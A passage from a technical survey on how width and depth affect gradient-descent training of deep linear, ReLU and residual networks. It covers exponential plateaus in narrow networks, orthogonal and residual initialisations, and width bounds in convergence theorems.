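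The extra factor of √L has the same origin as Du and Hu's bound for middle products. The gradient at layer i comes back from layer ℓ through the layers between them, and the resulting weight change travels forward through the same layers. If M is the product of those layers, a backward vector b returns as MMᵀb. Its average squared length is that of b multiplied by the mean of s⁴, where s is a singular value of M, and this mean is p + 1 for p wide linear layers. The changes from different layers therefore overlap, and summing these overlaps over all pairs of layers gives about ℓ³/3, compared with ℓ² if no direction were favoured. ReLU gates change the constant but not the power of ℓ.

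Jelassi and colleagues did not test whether the rule gives good learning rates in practice. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) reports experiments with linear networks of depth 3, 9 and 27, in which the learning rate with the lowest loss after 20 steps fell as depth increased. This offers some support for the direction of the effect, but three depths are too few to distinguish a power of 3/2 from a power of 1.

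### Following training in a joint limit

Results on the untrained kernel and on one step don't cover the whole of training. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derives equations for the loss of deep linear networks on random data. The width, the number of samples and the input dimension grow in proportion, but the depth and the number of steps stay fixed, so L/m still goes to zero. The equations track how the signals and errors at one step correlate with those at another, and their predictions agree with simulated networks, many of them of depth 4. The derivation uses dynamical mean field theory, a method from the physics of disordered magnets. To let the depth go to infinity as well, Bordelon and Pehlevan need residual connections, with each layer's contribution scaled by 1/√L. In their experiments, the best learning rate hardly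 changed with depth under this scaling, but shifted by several orders of magnitude without it.

*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* also gives a rate of convergence for linear residual networks with the same scaling. After any fixed number T of gradient steps, the output differs from a deterministic limit by at most C_T(m^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2)) in root mean square, even if L and m grow in proportion. The bound requires gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of each update.

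Without clipping, the output after one step on a single example (x, y) still converges in probability to eηy‖x‖²/n₀, so in the limit a learning rate of n₀/(e‖x‖²) would fit the example in that step. But at any fixed width, the mean square of the output goes to infinity with depth, because very rare draws of the initial weights produce enormous updates.

*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) studies nonlinear residual networks over a fixed number of steps and finds that finite depth contributes an error of order 1/L. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) gives a limit theorem with error bounds for gradient descent on residual networks with two-layer blocks.

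None of these four works proves that the loss of a network of given size converges to zero. The first three fix the number of training steps before the network grows, and constants such as C_T may increase with that number, so the limits do not cover training that continues until the loss vanishes. Residual scaling also removes the effect of L/m that makes plain networks hard to train. For a plain Gaussian network with a fixed positive L/m, there appears to be no rigorous description of training beyond the first few steps, apart from Du and Hu's guarantee for linear networks when the ratio is small enough.

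## Width that grows more slowly than depth

When the width m grows more slowly than the depth L, a typical Gaussian product shrinks its input to almost nothing. Gradient descent then starts on a plateau where the loss is high and almost flat. For deep linear networks, gradient descent provably takes exponentially many steps to cross this plateau. For ReLU networks, experiments show the same plateau, but no one appears to have published a proof.

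### Networks one neuron wide

Shamir considers L scalar weights drawn independently from a normal or uniform distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is a function of their product p, such as (p + 1)², the squared loss for an input of 1 and a target of −1. For any learning rate up to e^(cL), where c is a small constant, gradient descent needs at least exp(Ω(L)) steps to come within a fixed distance of the minimum loss. The probability that a random start needs fewer steps is exponentially small in L.

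The derivative with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others, which is tiny in a typical draw. The proof must also show that this product stays tiny as the weights move, which is difficult when some weights are near zero. If a weight is 10⁻⁶, moving it by 10⁻⁴ multiplies any product containing it by about 100. But a weight drawn from a bounded density is very unlikely to be smaller than e^(−CL), for a suitable constant C. When all the weights exceed this size, a move shorter than about e^(−CL)/√L can at most double the product of the others. The gradient is of order e^(−2CL), so moving that far takes exponentially many steps.

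Starting every weight close to 1 does not help if the target is −1. The product must change sign, so some weight has to cross zero. Gradient descent lowers all the weights at nearly the same rate, so the product becomes tiny before any weight reaches zero. When 100 weights have all fallen to 0.7, their product is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and they almost stop moving. Eventually one weight crosses zero, the others start to grow, and the network converges. Shamir's upper bound on the total time is also exponential in L, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

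Shamir's experiments with 25 × 25 matrices used minus the identity matrix as the target. For each depth from 2 to 8 and each kind of start, Shamir ran gradient descent 50 times, until the loss fell below 0.1 or a billion steps had passed. The number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth from a Gaussian start or from the identity plus very small noise, but not when the noise was larger, with a variance of 1/(25L) per entry. In experiments with other objectives, exponential slowdown was not particularly common.

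The shrinkage of random products cannot explain these results, because the networks were at least three times as wide as they were deep. At L/m = 0.32, a typical length falls by only about 15 per cent. The target is a likelier cause. Its determinant is −1, since 25 is odd, while a product very close to the identity has a positive determinant. Training that starts near the identity must therefore pass through a singular matrix, the obstacle that Luo and colleagues encountered with real weights. With very small noise, the problem is also close to 25 separate copies of the scalar chain with target −1. The experiment is therefore better evidence about difficult targets than about narrow layers.

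### Narrow linear networks

Hu and colleagues proved the lower bound for networks with many neurons per layer. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns the deep linear network f(x) = αW_L⋯W₁x, where α is a fixed output scale and the entries of Wᵢ are normal with mean 0 and variance σᵢ². Wᵢ has dᵢ rows, and d₀ is the input dimension. All of these widths, including the input and output dimensions, must be at most of order L^(1−γ) for some γ between 0 and 1. For example, the widths can grow as fast as √L when γ = 1/2 and must stay bounded when γ = 1.

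Some matrix fits the targets Y exactly, and the norms of X and Y are of order 1. Two further conditions concern the scale of the weights:

- The average squared length of the output is at most a polynomial in L times the squared length of the input.
- For every layer, dᵢσᵢ² is at least one over a polynomial in L.

If the learning rate is at most exp(cL^γ), then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for the first exp(Ω(L^γ)) steps. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 0.5‖Y‖², so the network learns practically nothing during these steps.

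For example, a network of width 10 with the usual weight variance of 1/10 typically shrinks a unit vector to a length of about 4 × 10⁻²³ after 1,000 layers. A change of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the length multiplies or divides this by about 1,600. The gradient is about as small, so at a learning rate of 1, moving a weight matrix by a thousandth of its size would take around 10²⁰ steps. After 100 layers, the typical length is about 0.006, which makes training slow but not hopeless. The theorem assumes that L is sufficiently large and does not specify the constants, so it does not give the depth at which a real network becomes untrainable.

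### How the proof works

The proof resembles Du and Hu's convergence proof but reaches the opposite conclusion. In both, the weights hardly move, so the weight products remain close to isometries in Du and Hu's proof and close to zero here, as they were at the start.

Dividing each weight matrix by √dᵢ σᵢ makes it preserve squared lengths on average. When a product of at least L/10 consecutive normalized matrices acts on a fixed unit vector, the squared length of the result is a product of independent factors Z = χ²_d/d, where d is the width of each layer. Each factor has mean 1, so the mean squared length stays at 1 even when typical lengths shrink. Hu and colleagues therefore average the length itself, which requires the half-moment, the mean of √Z. They show that it is at most 1 − 0.1/d. For wide layers it is about 1 − 1/(4d).

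The square root is the best power because, in the log-normal approximation, the mean of Z^λ is about exp(−λ(1 − λ)/d), which is smallest at λ = 1/2. Multiplying these means over at least L/10 layers of width at most of order L^(1−γ) gives an average length of exp(−Ω(L^γ)). Markov's inequality then shows that the length is exponentially small except with exponentially small probability.

The next step is to extend this from one vector to the whole matrix. Hu and colleagues use a covering argument with small blocks of coordinates, but a shorter argument also works. The largest singular value of a matrix is at most the square root of the sum of its columns' squared lengths. Each column is the image of one coordinate vector, so it is exponentially short, and the number of columns is at most of order L. Thus, with high probability, every long product has norm at most e^(−E), where E is a constant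 times L^γ. Short products need not shrink, but with probability close to 1 none of them has a norm above a constant multiple of L³.

Now suppose each normalised matrix changes by at most e^(−0.6E), in any direction. We can expand a product of at least L/4 layers as Du and Hu do. A term in which only one layer contributes its change is at most about L³e^(−1.6E), because at least one of the two unchanged products beside that layer has L/10 layers or more. A term in which two or more layers contribute their changes is at most a polynomial in L times e^(−1.2E). For large L, these terms together are smaller than e^(−E), so long products stay exponentially small everywhere in this neighbourhood of the start.

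Of the two weight products in the gradient for layer i, at least one has L/4 layers or more. The gradient is therefore at most e^(−0.9E)/(√dᵢ σᵢ). To leave the neighbourhood, some layer must move by more than √dᵢ σᵢ e^(−0.6E). Dividing distance by speed gives at least

dᵢσᵢ² · e^(0.3E)/η

steps, where η is the learning rate. With η at most e^(0.2E) and dᵢσᵢ² at least one over a polynomial in L, this is still exponential in L^γ.

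### The boundary in experiments

Hu and colleagues trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700, starting from either Gaussian or orthogonal weights. The task was the same for every network, with 16 random inputs of 1,024 coordinates and targets produced by a random linear map to 10 outputs. Heat maps show the loss after 1,258 and 10,000 steps, relative to its starting value.

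With both Gaussian and orthogonal initialization, there was a sharp boundary between networks that had trained and networks that had not. The required width grew in proportion to depth with Gaussian initialization, but was roughly the same at every depth with orthogonal initialization.

If training takes about exp(cL/m) steps for some constant c, the networks that finish within t steps are those with L/m below (log t)/c, so the boundary should be a straight line. It should also shift slowly towards narrower networks as t increases, because going from 1,258 to 10,000 steps raises log t by less than a third. However, the experiment cannot distinguish a required width of order L from one of order L/log L, because log L changes by a factor of only 1.4 between depths of 100 and 700, and the boundary has some thickness.

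The theorem does not quite cover the experiment, since the input dimension of 1,024 is larger than every width in the heat maps. This matters little, because the input and output dimensions enter the proof only through factors polynomial in L.

### Which conditions the plateau depends on

The proof still works when only some layers are narrow, because it needs long products to shrink, and the shrinkage depends on the sum of the reciprocal widths. If every second layer is narrow and the others are very wide, the exponent is halved. Even a single block of narrow layers is enough if its length divided by its width grows like a power of L. The gradient for each layer outside the block contains the whole block, and the gradient for each layer inside contains at least about half of it. The argument then works as before, as long as the other widths are polynomial in L.

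Widening a single layer doesn't fix a narrow network either, because it removes only one term from the sum. This is consistent with Nguyen's theorem, which requires only one wide layer but treats the depth as a constant.

The condition that no layer's scale vanishes excludes an initialization that would avoid a slow start. Suppose the hidden layers start with larger weights that exactly offset the typical shrinkage, and the last layer starts with exponentially small weights that keep the output small. This initialization satisfies the condition on the output, but the last layer can start learning immediately because its gradient contains only the hidden layers' product, which is no longer tiny.

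The limit on the learning rate, exp(cL^γ), far exceeds any rate used in practice. To cross the plateau quickly, the rate would have to be large enough to make up for the tiny gradient. Once the weights left the plateau, the gradient would grow by the same enormous factor, and the next step would overshoot unless the rate fell at just the right moment.

Ordinary momentum does not help much. If each step keeps nine tenths of the previous movement, the weights travel at most ten times as far. Training on random batches does not help either, because the gradient for any batch contains the same products of weight matrices. The sampling noise is therefore as small as the gradient, and the lower bound still holds.

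### Adaptive optimisers on the plateau

The optimiser RMSprop divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and Adam combines this with momentum. Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021), in *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods*, explain the advantage of this rescaling with a chain of L equal positive weights below 1, an input of 1 and a target of 1. Under gradient flow, the time to reach the solution is at least about w^(2−L)/(L − 2), where w is the starting weight. For 100 weights of 0.5, this is more than 10²⁷. Under RMSprop, the running average lags behind the growing gradient, so the gradient divided by the average is at least 1 at any depth. The weights therefore move at a speed of at least 1 and go from 0.5 to 1 in about half a unit of time.

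Orvieto and colleagues observed the same difference in wider networks. They trained a ReLU network with 128 layers of 32 neurons on Fashion-MNIST, using He initialisation and ten random seeds. RMSprop trained it successfully, while stochastic gradient descent had difficulty leaving the plateau. This network has L/m = 4, for which the log-normal law gives a median squared length of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005.

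They also explain why noise is a poor remedy. Stochastic gradient descent can escape a saddle along directions in which the loss curves downwards, and it escapes faster when the curvature is stronger. But the second derivatives of the loss also contain long products of weights, so the curvature vanishes along with the gradient. In scalar chains, adding noise to the updates sped up gradient descent, but it remained orders of magnitude slower than RMSprop at every noise level they tried.

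*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) reports similar behaviour in linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, where gradient descent with a small learning rate took much longer to escape when it started near a saddle. Those networks had only three layers, so the result concerns saddles in general and not the effect of depth.

None of this proves that adaptive methods converge when L/m grows without limit. Standard implementations also add a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, to the average before dividing. If the gradients are around 10⁻²², as in the example of 1,000 layers of width 10, the constant dominates the average, and the method again takes tiny steps.

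### Rescaling the weights

Larger starting weights can restore the typical length of a signal, but the mean squared output of a linear network then grows like exp(L/m). This violates Theorem 5.1's condition on the output, so the lower bound no longer applies. Du and Hu's convergence theorem does not apply either, because the matrix products are not near-isometries.

Rescaling does not stop the matrix product from approaching rank one, because it leaves the ratio s₁/s₂ unchanged, and that ratio is about exp(q/(2m)) after q layers. The Gram matrix P(0) is a sum over layers. With two inputs and two outputs, layer i's contribution in the weakest direction, relative to the strongest, is reduced by a factor of about exp(−i/m) from the layers before it and about exp(−(L − i)/m) from those after it. These factors multiply to exp(−L/m) for every layer, so the whole sum is reduced by about the same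 amount in that direction. At L/m = 10, that component of the error would initially shrink about 22,000 times more slowly than the fastest one.

This estimate covers only the beginning of training, since P(t) can change once the weights move. With a single output, the problem is milder even at the start. The first layer receives undistorted inputs, and the product of the later layers is a single row vector, which has only one singular value and so cannot become ill-conditioned. The overall size of P(0) still varies between random draws, and at L/m = 10 one standard deviation is a factor of about 90.

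Kogler and colleagues propose reducing this variation by generating a number of candidate initializations proportional to √L and keeping the one whose output length is closest to 1. This corrects the length but not the angles between outputs.

Rescaling works better with tanh, which holds the length of a signal near a fixed value, so the weight variance can be chosen to control the distance between two nearby inputs. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculates that, for a bias variance of 0.05, the weight variance multiplied by m must exceed its infinite-width value by about 8/m to preserve this distance in a typical network. At width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output with the infinite-width variance, and 0.83 times with the corrected variance. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at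 this width, the corrected initialization gave slightly higher accuracy than standard rules in shallow networks and much higher accuracy in deep ones, where most standard rules failed.

Caesar also resolves a disagreement about the direction of the correction. Averages over many networks suggested that the variance should not increase, whereas simulations suggested that it should. At the infinite-width setting, the average squared distance grows while the typical distance shrinks, and someone who trains one network needs the typical value.

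Three or more inputs would still pose a problem in very deep tanh networks. The differences between nearby inputs pass through almost the same product of derivative matrices, which turns them towards one direction. Correcting the variance can preserve the length of these differences, but it cannot keep them from becoming parallel.

### The logarithmic gap for linear networks

For linear networks with the standard scaling, theorems cover both sides of the transition but leave a gap. Du and Hu prove that gradient descent converges at widths above CL, ignoring a logarithmic term in their condition, where C depends on the data. Hu and colleagues prove that it is exponentially slow at widths below L^(1−γ). Width L/log L falls in the gap, because it exceeds L^(1−γ) for every fixed γ once L is large.

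At m = L/log L, the typical length after L layers is

exp(−L/(2m)) = exp(−(log L)/2) = 1/√L.

The shrinkage is only polynomial in L. At depth 1,000, the width is about 145 and the typical length about 0.03. The initial Gram matrix is then typically about 1,000 times smaller than in a wide network, and near-alignment of the outputs can weaken some directions by a similar factor. This suggests that training slows by a power of L. The lower-bound argument also fails here, because it multiplies the small products by factors as large as L³, which now outweigh the shrinkage.

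The argument extends somewhat beyond the theorem's stated range. It requires exp(−cL/m) to be smaller than those polynomial factors, which holds if m is below a small enough multiple of L/log L. Gradient descent then takes at least exp(c′L/m) steps for some constant c′. The table shows the consequences for several widths.

| Width m | Typical length after L layers | Steps needed by gradient descent |
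|---|---|---|
| √L | exp(−√L/2) | At least exp(Ω(√L)), by Theorem 5.1 |
| L/(log L)² | exp(−(log L)²/2) | More than any power of L, by extending the proof |
| L/log L | 1/√L | Unknown, possibly polynomial in L |
| A small multiple of L | A small constant | Unknown, possibly independent of L |
| CL, with C large enough | Close to 1 | Independent of L, by Du and Hu |

A proof of convergence inside the gap would have to replace near-isometry with a weaker condition. Du and Hu's induction requires every partial product to preserve length up to a constant factor in all the relevant directions, but at m = L/log L some directions shrink by powers of L. Allowing such factors throughout the proof would also let the weights move much farther.

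Recent work does not appear to close the gap. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) has a lemma on Gaussian initialization, but it fixes the depth and lets the widths grow in proportion to the input dimension. Mu and Klabjan's theorem guarantees only a small gradient, and the gradient is already small on the plateau. Their rate slows with depth, and whether this is unavoidable is also open. In their experiments, smooth networks whose layers share weights trained more slowly at greater depth. Mu and Klabjan used generative AI to help formulate claims and to write and check proofs.

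### ReLU networks

Very narrow ReLU networks can also fail because every gate in some layer is closed for an input. The output and the gradients for that input are then zero, so gradient descent cannot learn from it. Given that the signal has reached a layer, all its gates are closed with probability 2^(−m). *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) reports that ten-layer networks collapse in about 1 per cent of draws at width 10 and in more than 60 per cent at width 3. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, show that depth can increase indefinitely without this problem if width increases too. A width of a few times log L is enough for a fixed input. Networks of width √L therefore rarely die at large depth, and the obstacle to training them is exponential shrinkage.

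Orvieto and colleagues measured this shrinkage on Fashion-MNIST and found that gradients and curvature vanished with depth in ReLU networks of width √L but stayed stable in wide ones. They wrote in 2021 that the case of sub-linear width "remains open for theoretical analysis". Their theorem shows that a width proportional to depth keeps the median squared length stable, but it does not prove that narrower networks fail to train. Hu and colleagues had already proved that narrower linear networks fail to train.

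Much of that proof carries over to ReLU networks without biases. For a fixed input, the gates behave like independent coin flips at initialization, so each layer multiplies the average length of a signal by about exp(−5/(8m)), compared with exp(−1/(4m)) for linear layers. Long products are therefore exponentially small, and short ones are at most polynomially large. The output is close to zero, so the loss is close to half the squared norm of the targets, and the first gradient is exponentially small. In the surrogate network of Noy and colleagues, whose gates never switch, the rest of the proof also carries over.

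The hard step for an ordinary ReLU network is controlling which gates switch as the weights move. A switched gate changes the product, so the expansion around the starting products no longer holds. The count of switched gates by Allen-Zhu and colleagues does not apply directly, because it assumes hidden vectors with lengths near 1. Here the hidden vectors are exponentially short, so even a tiny disturbance might be large relative to them.

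A rough argument suggests that this step is manageable, because the neighbourhood in the linear proof is exponentially small while the gates are only polynomially close to switching. There are about nLm weighted sums for n training inputs. With high probability, the absolute value of each sum, divided by the length of the vector that produced it, is at least one over a polynomial in n and L. To keep the gates from switching, the change in a hidden vector must therefore be small relative to that vector's length. The coin-flip model helps here too, because the direction that a product of layers stretches most is uniformly random relative to the fixed input. A hidden vector is therefore unlikely to be shorter than the most stretched vector by more than a polynomial factor.

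These estimates imply that no gate changes state on any training input while the weights stay in the neighbourhood. Each input then passes through a fixed product of matrices, and the rest of the proof for linear networks applies. Gradient descent would therefore be exponentially slow for ReLU networks with widths up to L^(1−γ), if the number of samples is at most polynomial in L. This argument is a sketch, and a full proof would have to handle all the layers and inputs together.

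If the biases were also trained, gradient descent could quickly fit the average target, because the output bias does not pass through any matrix product. The plateau would lie near the loss of the best constant prediction. The biases in the last few layers would also receive gradients of ordinary size, and their movement could switch many gates, which the argument above does not cover.

Results for other nonlinear networks do not settle the question either. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calculates the length of the first plateau for smooth activation functions under gradient flow. This length depends on the number of layers that suppress the signal rather than on the total depth. That plateau arises because some layers start with very small weights, whereas narrow Gaussian networks plateau even when their weights start at the standard scale. Wang's convergence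 theorem requires far wider networks.

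## Initialisations and architectures that remove or weaken the depth requirement

Gradient descent stalls in narrow Gaussian networks because every layer multiplies a signal by a random factor, and the fluctuations add up over the depth. If each factor fluctuates less, a network of the same depth can be narrower. For some initialisations and architectures, the required width does not grow with depth.

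### Orthogonal weights in linear networks

Hu and colleagues draw each square weight matrix of a deep linear network uniformly from the orthogonal matrices and multiply it by √m. The first matrix has perpendicular columns of length √m, and the last has perpendicular rows of the same length. The output scale is the one Du and Hu use. The width m must be at least the input dimension and at least

C · r̃κ² · (d_out(1 + ‖Φ‖²) + log(r/p)),

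where r̃ is the stable rank of the inputs and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the Gaussian theorem. The depth L does not appear. It enters only the learning rate, which may be at most d_out/(2L‖X‖²). At that rate, each step multiplies the gap between the loss and its minimum by at most 1 − 1/(4κ). For κ = 1, a millionfold reduction takes 49 steps.

The Gaussian proof needs m well above L so that products of weight matrices concentrate and nearly preserve length. With orthogonal initialisation, every partial product in the gradient is an exact isometry after scaling, so this step needs no covering argument and has no probability of failure. Randomness affects only the starting output, because the last matrix projects an m-dimensional vector onto a random subspace of dimension d_out. The log(r/p) term in the width bound accounts for this randomness.

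The Gaussian proof also needs m above L³R²κ, where one factor of L comes from the √L by which a middle product can stretch a vector. With orthogonal weights that stretch is exactly 1. If every layer moves by at most R, the relative change in any product is at most

(1 + R/√m)^L − 1,

which stays below 0.1 once m exceeds a constant times (LR)². Since R is proportional to 1/L, the product LR does not depend on depth.

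In the earlier example with r = 20, d_out = 10 and κ = 1, and with the unspecified constants again set to 1, this step needs a width of about 1.4 million at every depth. The width needed in the Gaussian proof grows with depth and is several billion at depth 100. Neither number is a practical guide to how wide a network should be.

In the heat-map experiment, orthogonal networks trained successfully at widths below the input dimension, which the theorem does not cover. This suggests that the theorem's width requirement is stricter than necessary.

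Orthogonal initialisation worked in practice before its benefit was proved. A 2018 paper by Lechao Xiao and colleagues was subtitled "How to train 10,000-layer vanilla convolutional neural networks". Hu and colleagues cite it among the studies in which orthogonal weights sped up the training of nonlinear networks that operate in a nearly linear regime. A tanh neuron is nearly linear when its input is small, but a ReLU neuron is not, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero however small the signal.

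### Orthogonal weights with ReLU

For ReLU networks, orthogonal weights remove only part of the fluctuation. Take a unit vector h and a weight matrix √2·Q, where Q is a random orthogonal matrix. The vector u = Qh has length exactly 1 and a uniformly random direction. Flipping the sign of a row of Q does not change the distribution of Q, so each gate is open with probability one half, independently of |uᵢ|. The squared length after the ReLU is twice the sum of uᵢ² over the open neurons, and its mean is 1.

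For a uniformly random direction, uᵢ⁴ averages 3/(m(m + 2)), and uᵢ²uⱼ² averages 1/(m(m + 2)) when i and j differ. One neuron is open with probability 1/2 and two given neurons with probability 1/4, so the mean square is

4 · [3m/2 + m(m − 1)/4] / (m(m + 2)) = (m + 5)/(m + 2) = 1 + 3/(m + 2).

With orthogonal weights, the variance per layer is 3/(m + 2), compared with 5/m for Gaussian weights. The orthogonal layer's variance comes only from the gate factor, whose mean square is 1 + 3/(m + 2). A Gaussian layer multiplies the same gate factor by an independent χ²ₘ/m, whose mean square is 1 + 2/m, so the mean square of the product is (1 + 3/(m + 2))(1 + 2/m) = 1 + 5/m.

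The log-variance of an orthogonal ReLU network is thus about 3L/m. At a depth and width of 100, the median squared length is about 0.23, compared with 0.08 for a Gaussian network. In this respect, an orthogonal network of width 600 behaves like a Gaussian one of width 1,000. Orthogonal initialisation therefore reduces the width needed, but that width must still grow in proportion to depth.

The largest singular value of an orthogonal ReLU product also grows like √L. At infinite width, the method that gave 2eL for the largest squared singular value of a Gaussian ReLU product gives about eL for an orthogonal one, the same as for a linear Gaussian product. At depth 100, the orthogonal ReLU and linear Gaussian products both stretch their most favourable direction by a factor of about 16. With ReLU, an orthogonal start therefore loses both of the savings it gave in the linear proof, even without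 counting the gates that switch during training. No theorem appears to give a depth-independent width for a plain ReLU network with an ordinary orthogonal start.

A suitable initialisation can avoid the problem early in training. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, two neurons with opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights together pass their input on unchanged. A ReLU network built from such pairs can therefore start as an exactly isometric linear network of half the width. But training changes the two neurons in a pair differently, so their nonlinearities no longer cancel exactly.

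### Shaped activations

A less drastic remedy is to bring the activation function closer to a straight line. Suppose it has slope a for positive inputs and slope b for negative ones, with a² = 1 + t and b² = 1 − t. Then t = 0 gives a linear layer, and t = 1 gives a ReLU with the usual doubling of the weight variance. The calculation above gives these variances for the squared length in each layer:

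| Activation | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (t = 0) | 2/m | 0 |
| Slopes set by t | (2 + 3t²)/m | 3t²/(m + 2) |
| ReLU (t = 1) | 5/m | 3/(m + 2) |

Choosing t = 1/√L makes the gates contribute about 3/m to the log-variance over the whole network, whatever its depth. With Gaussian weights, the 2L/m term from the random lengths remains. Orthogonal weights remove that term too, so the total log-variance no longer grows with depth.

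The same choice slows the alignment of inputs. At infinite width, a layer changes the angle θ between two inputs according to

cos θ′ = cos θ + (a − b)²/(2π) · (sin θ − θ cos θ).

For small t, (a − b)² is close to t², so setting t = 1/√L keeps the total change over L layers bounded. After 100 such layers, two inputs that start perpendicular are still about 82 degrees apart, compared with about 5 degrees for ReLU. The network as a whole is still nonlinear, because the slight bends in its many layers add up to a change of fixed size.

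The shaped activations of Li, Nica and Roy use this idea, but it settles only how the untrained network behaves. During training, a switched gate changes a neuron's slope by about t, so each switch disturbs the network less. But the gradient bound of Allen-Zhu and colleagues relies on the same jump in slope, and a smaller jump weakens it. Nobody appears to have worked out how these two effects balance when the slope depends on L.

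### Residual connections at initialisation

With the skip connections of a residual network, a layer has to supply only a change to the signal. In a linear residual network with branches scaled by 1/√L, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (1/√L) W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1},

where the entries of W_ℓ have variance 1/m. If ĥ is the unit vector along h_{ℓ−1}, the layer multiplies the squared length by

1 + (2/√L) · ĥᵀWĥ + (1/L) · ‖Wĥ‖².

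The inner product ĥᵀWĥ is normal with variance 1/m, so the middle term has variance 4/(Lm). The last term has variance 2/(L²m). The two are uncorrelated, because flipping the sign of W reverses the first and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the variances over L layers gives

4/m + 2/(Lm).

So the variance of the log squared length is about 4/m at any depth, compared with 2L/m for a plain linear network. At width 100 and depth 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.2, compared with 4.5 for the plain network. The mean squared length grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L)^L, which never exceeds e.

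The skip connection helps little without the scaling. If each branch is added at full strength, the mean squared length doubles at every layer, and the log-variance is still about 1.5L/m.

The result also holds when each branch multiplies by a matrix, applies a ReLU and multiplies by a second Gaussian matrix. The main signal travels along the skip path, which has no ReLU gates, so the gates affect only the size of the small term that the branch adds. Their noise is therefore of order 1/(L²m) per layer, and its total vanishes as L grows.

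Experiments in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* show the same separation of width from depth during training. With the depth fixed at 12,288, the error relative to the limiting output fell as 1/√m with increasing width m throughout training. With the width fixed at 12,288, the error fell as 1/L with increasing depth L after the first few training steps, until the error from finite width dominated. The 1/√L rate in the paper's theorem is therefore probably not tight.

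Many proofs use the smaller branch scale 1/L. The largest singular value of a wide Gaussian matrix is about 2, so each layer then changes the length of any vector by a factor between 1 − 2/L and 1 + 2/L. In a deep network, the whole product changes the length of every vector by a factor between about e⁻² and e², or 0.14 and 7.4. This bound holds for all directions at once and does not rely on cancellation between layers. The log-variance for a fixed vector is about 4/(Lm), so the fluctuations shrink as depth grows.

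### Width bounds for linear residual networks

In their work on linear residual networks, Zou and colleagues study

f(x) = B(I + W_L) ⋯ (I + W₁)Ax.

Training starts with every W at zero, keeps A and B fixed at random Gaussian values, and updates only the W matrices. The hidden product therefore starts as the identity. As long as no W has a singular value above 0.5/L, the product multiplies the length of any vector by a factor between 0.5 and 1.65.

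Gradient descent provably converges linearly if the width is at least of order r · d_out · κ², up to a logarithm of n, and at least of order d_in + d_out, where d_in is the input dimension. It takes on the order of κ · log(1/ε) steps. None of these bounds depends on the depth L. With random batches of b examples, the width bound grows by a factor of n²/b², apart from logarithms.

In experiments with 1,000 random inputs of dimension 10, residual networks converged at nearly the same speed at every depth tested, up to 20 layers at width 40 and 100 layers at width 200. Plain Gaussian networks converged more slowly as depth increased.

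Even the dependence on rκ² can be avoided. Zou and colleagues also consider a network in which A copies the input into d_in coordinates and B reads the output from d_out different ones, so the initial output is zero. If B also multiplies what it reads by a large enough constant, gradient descent converges at width d_in + d_out. The large output scale lets tiny changes in the weights fit the targets, as large width does in Du and Hu's theorem. In both cases, the drawback is that the hidden layers barely change.

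Gradient descent can fail at any width if A copies the input into the first coordinates and B reads from those same coordinates. Zou and colleagues tried this with ten hidden layers and targets close to −x, and the loss got stuck at both width 40 and width 200. Only ten coordinates in each layer became non-zero, so the effective width was always 10. Training would have had to turn the identity into minus the identity, much as in Shamir's matrix experiments.

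*Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* (Wu, Wang and Ma, 2019) requires a similarly small width. It starts the last layer at zero and the others at the identity, and the width needs only to reach the input dimension, whatever the depth. According to Zou and colleagues, the theorem assumes whitened data and its bound on the number of steps is of order L³ · log(1/ε), so the guaranteed training time still depends on the depth L.

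### Width bounds for nonlinear residual networks

Allen-Zhu and colleagues extend their ReLU theorem to residual layers of the form

h_ℓ = ReLU(h_{ℓ−1} + τW_ℓh_{ℓ−1}),

with τ of order 1/(L log m). This small scale bounds the stretch of any product of consecutive residual layers by 1.01, which replaces the √L of the plain network. The lower bound on lengths uses the fact that few gates close. At least a quarter of the coordinates start above 0.6/√m. At each layer, at most a fraction 1/(10L) of these drop out, and the rest fall by at most 1/(10L√m). After L layers, roughly nine tenths of them remain, all above 0.5/√m, so the squared length is at least 1/20.

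Several powers of L disappear from the proof as a result. A weight change of size ω alters the hidden vectors by an amount of order ω, rather than the ωL^(3/2) allowed in the plain proof, and at most about mω^(2/3) gates switch per layer, without the extra factor of L. However, the width in their final theorem is still polynomial in n, L and 1/δ, and the number of steps is again of order n⁶L²/δ² · log(1/ε). They did not work out how far the exponent of L in the width falls. The proof still uses the worst-case count of switched gates, which produces the sixth root in the plain theorem.

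*Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks*, by Talha Cihad Gulcu, tabulates two bounds that Zhang and colleagues proved for ReLU residual networks. With branches scaled by 1/L, the bound requires a width of at least the larger of L and a constant times n²⁴. With 1/√L, it requires a width of order n²⁴L⁷. The 1/√L scale, which keeps fluctuations at 4/m, is therefore much harder to handle in the proof than 1/L. Zou and colleagues cite a theorem of Frei and colleagues in which the required width grows only logarithmically with depth, though still as a high power of n.

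Gulcu's theorem requires a width proportional to n and independent of depth. It covers the squared loss, inputs of length 1, and activation functions with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. The branches have scale 1/(L√m) with weights of variance 1, the output weights stay fixed, and the depth must exceed some threshold. The constant in front of n is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix of the data. That eigenvalue can shrink as the data set grows, so the required width may grow faster than linearly in n.

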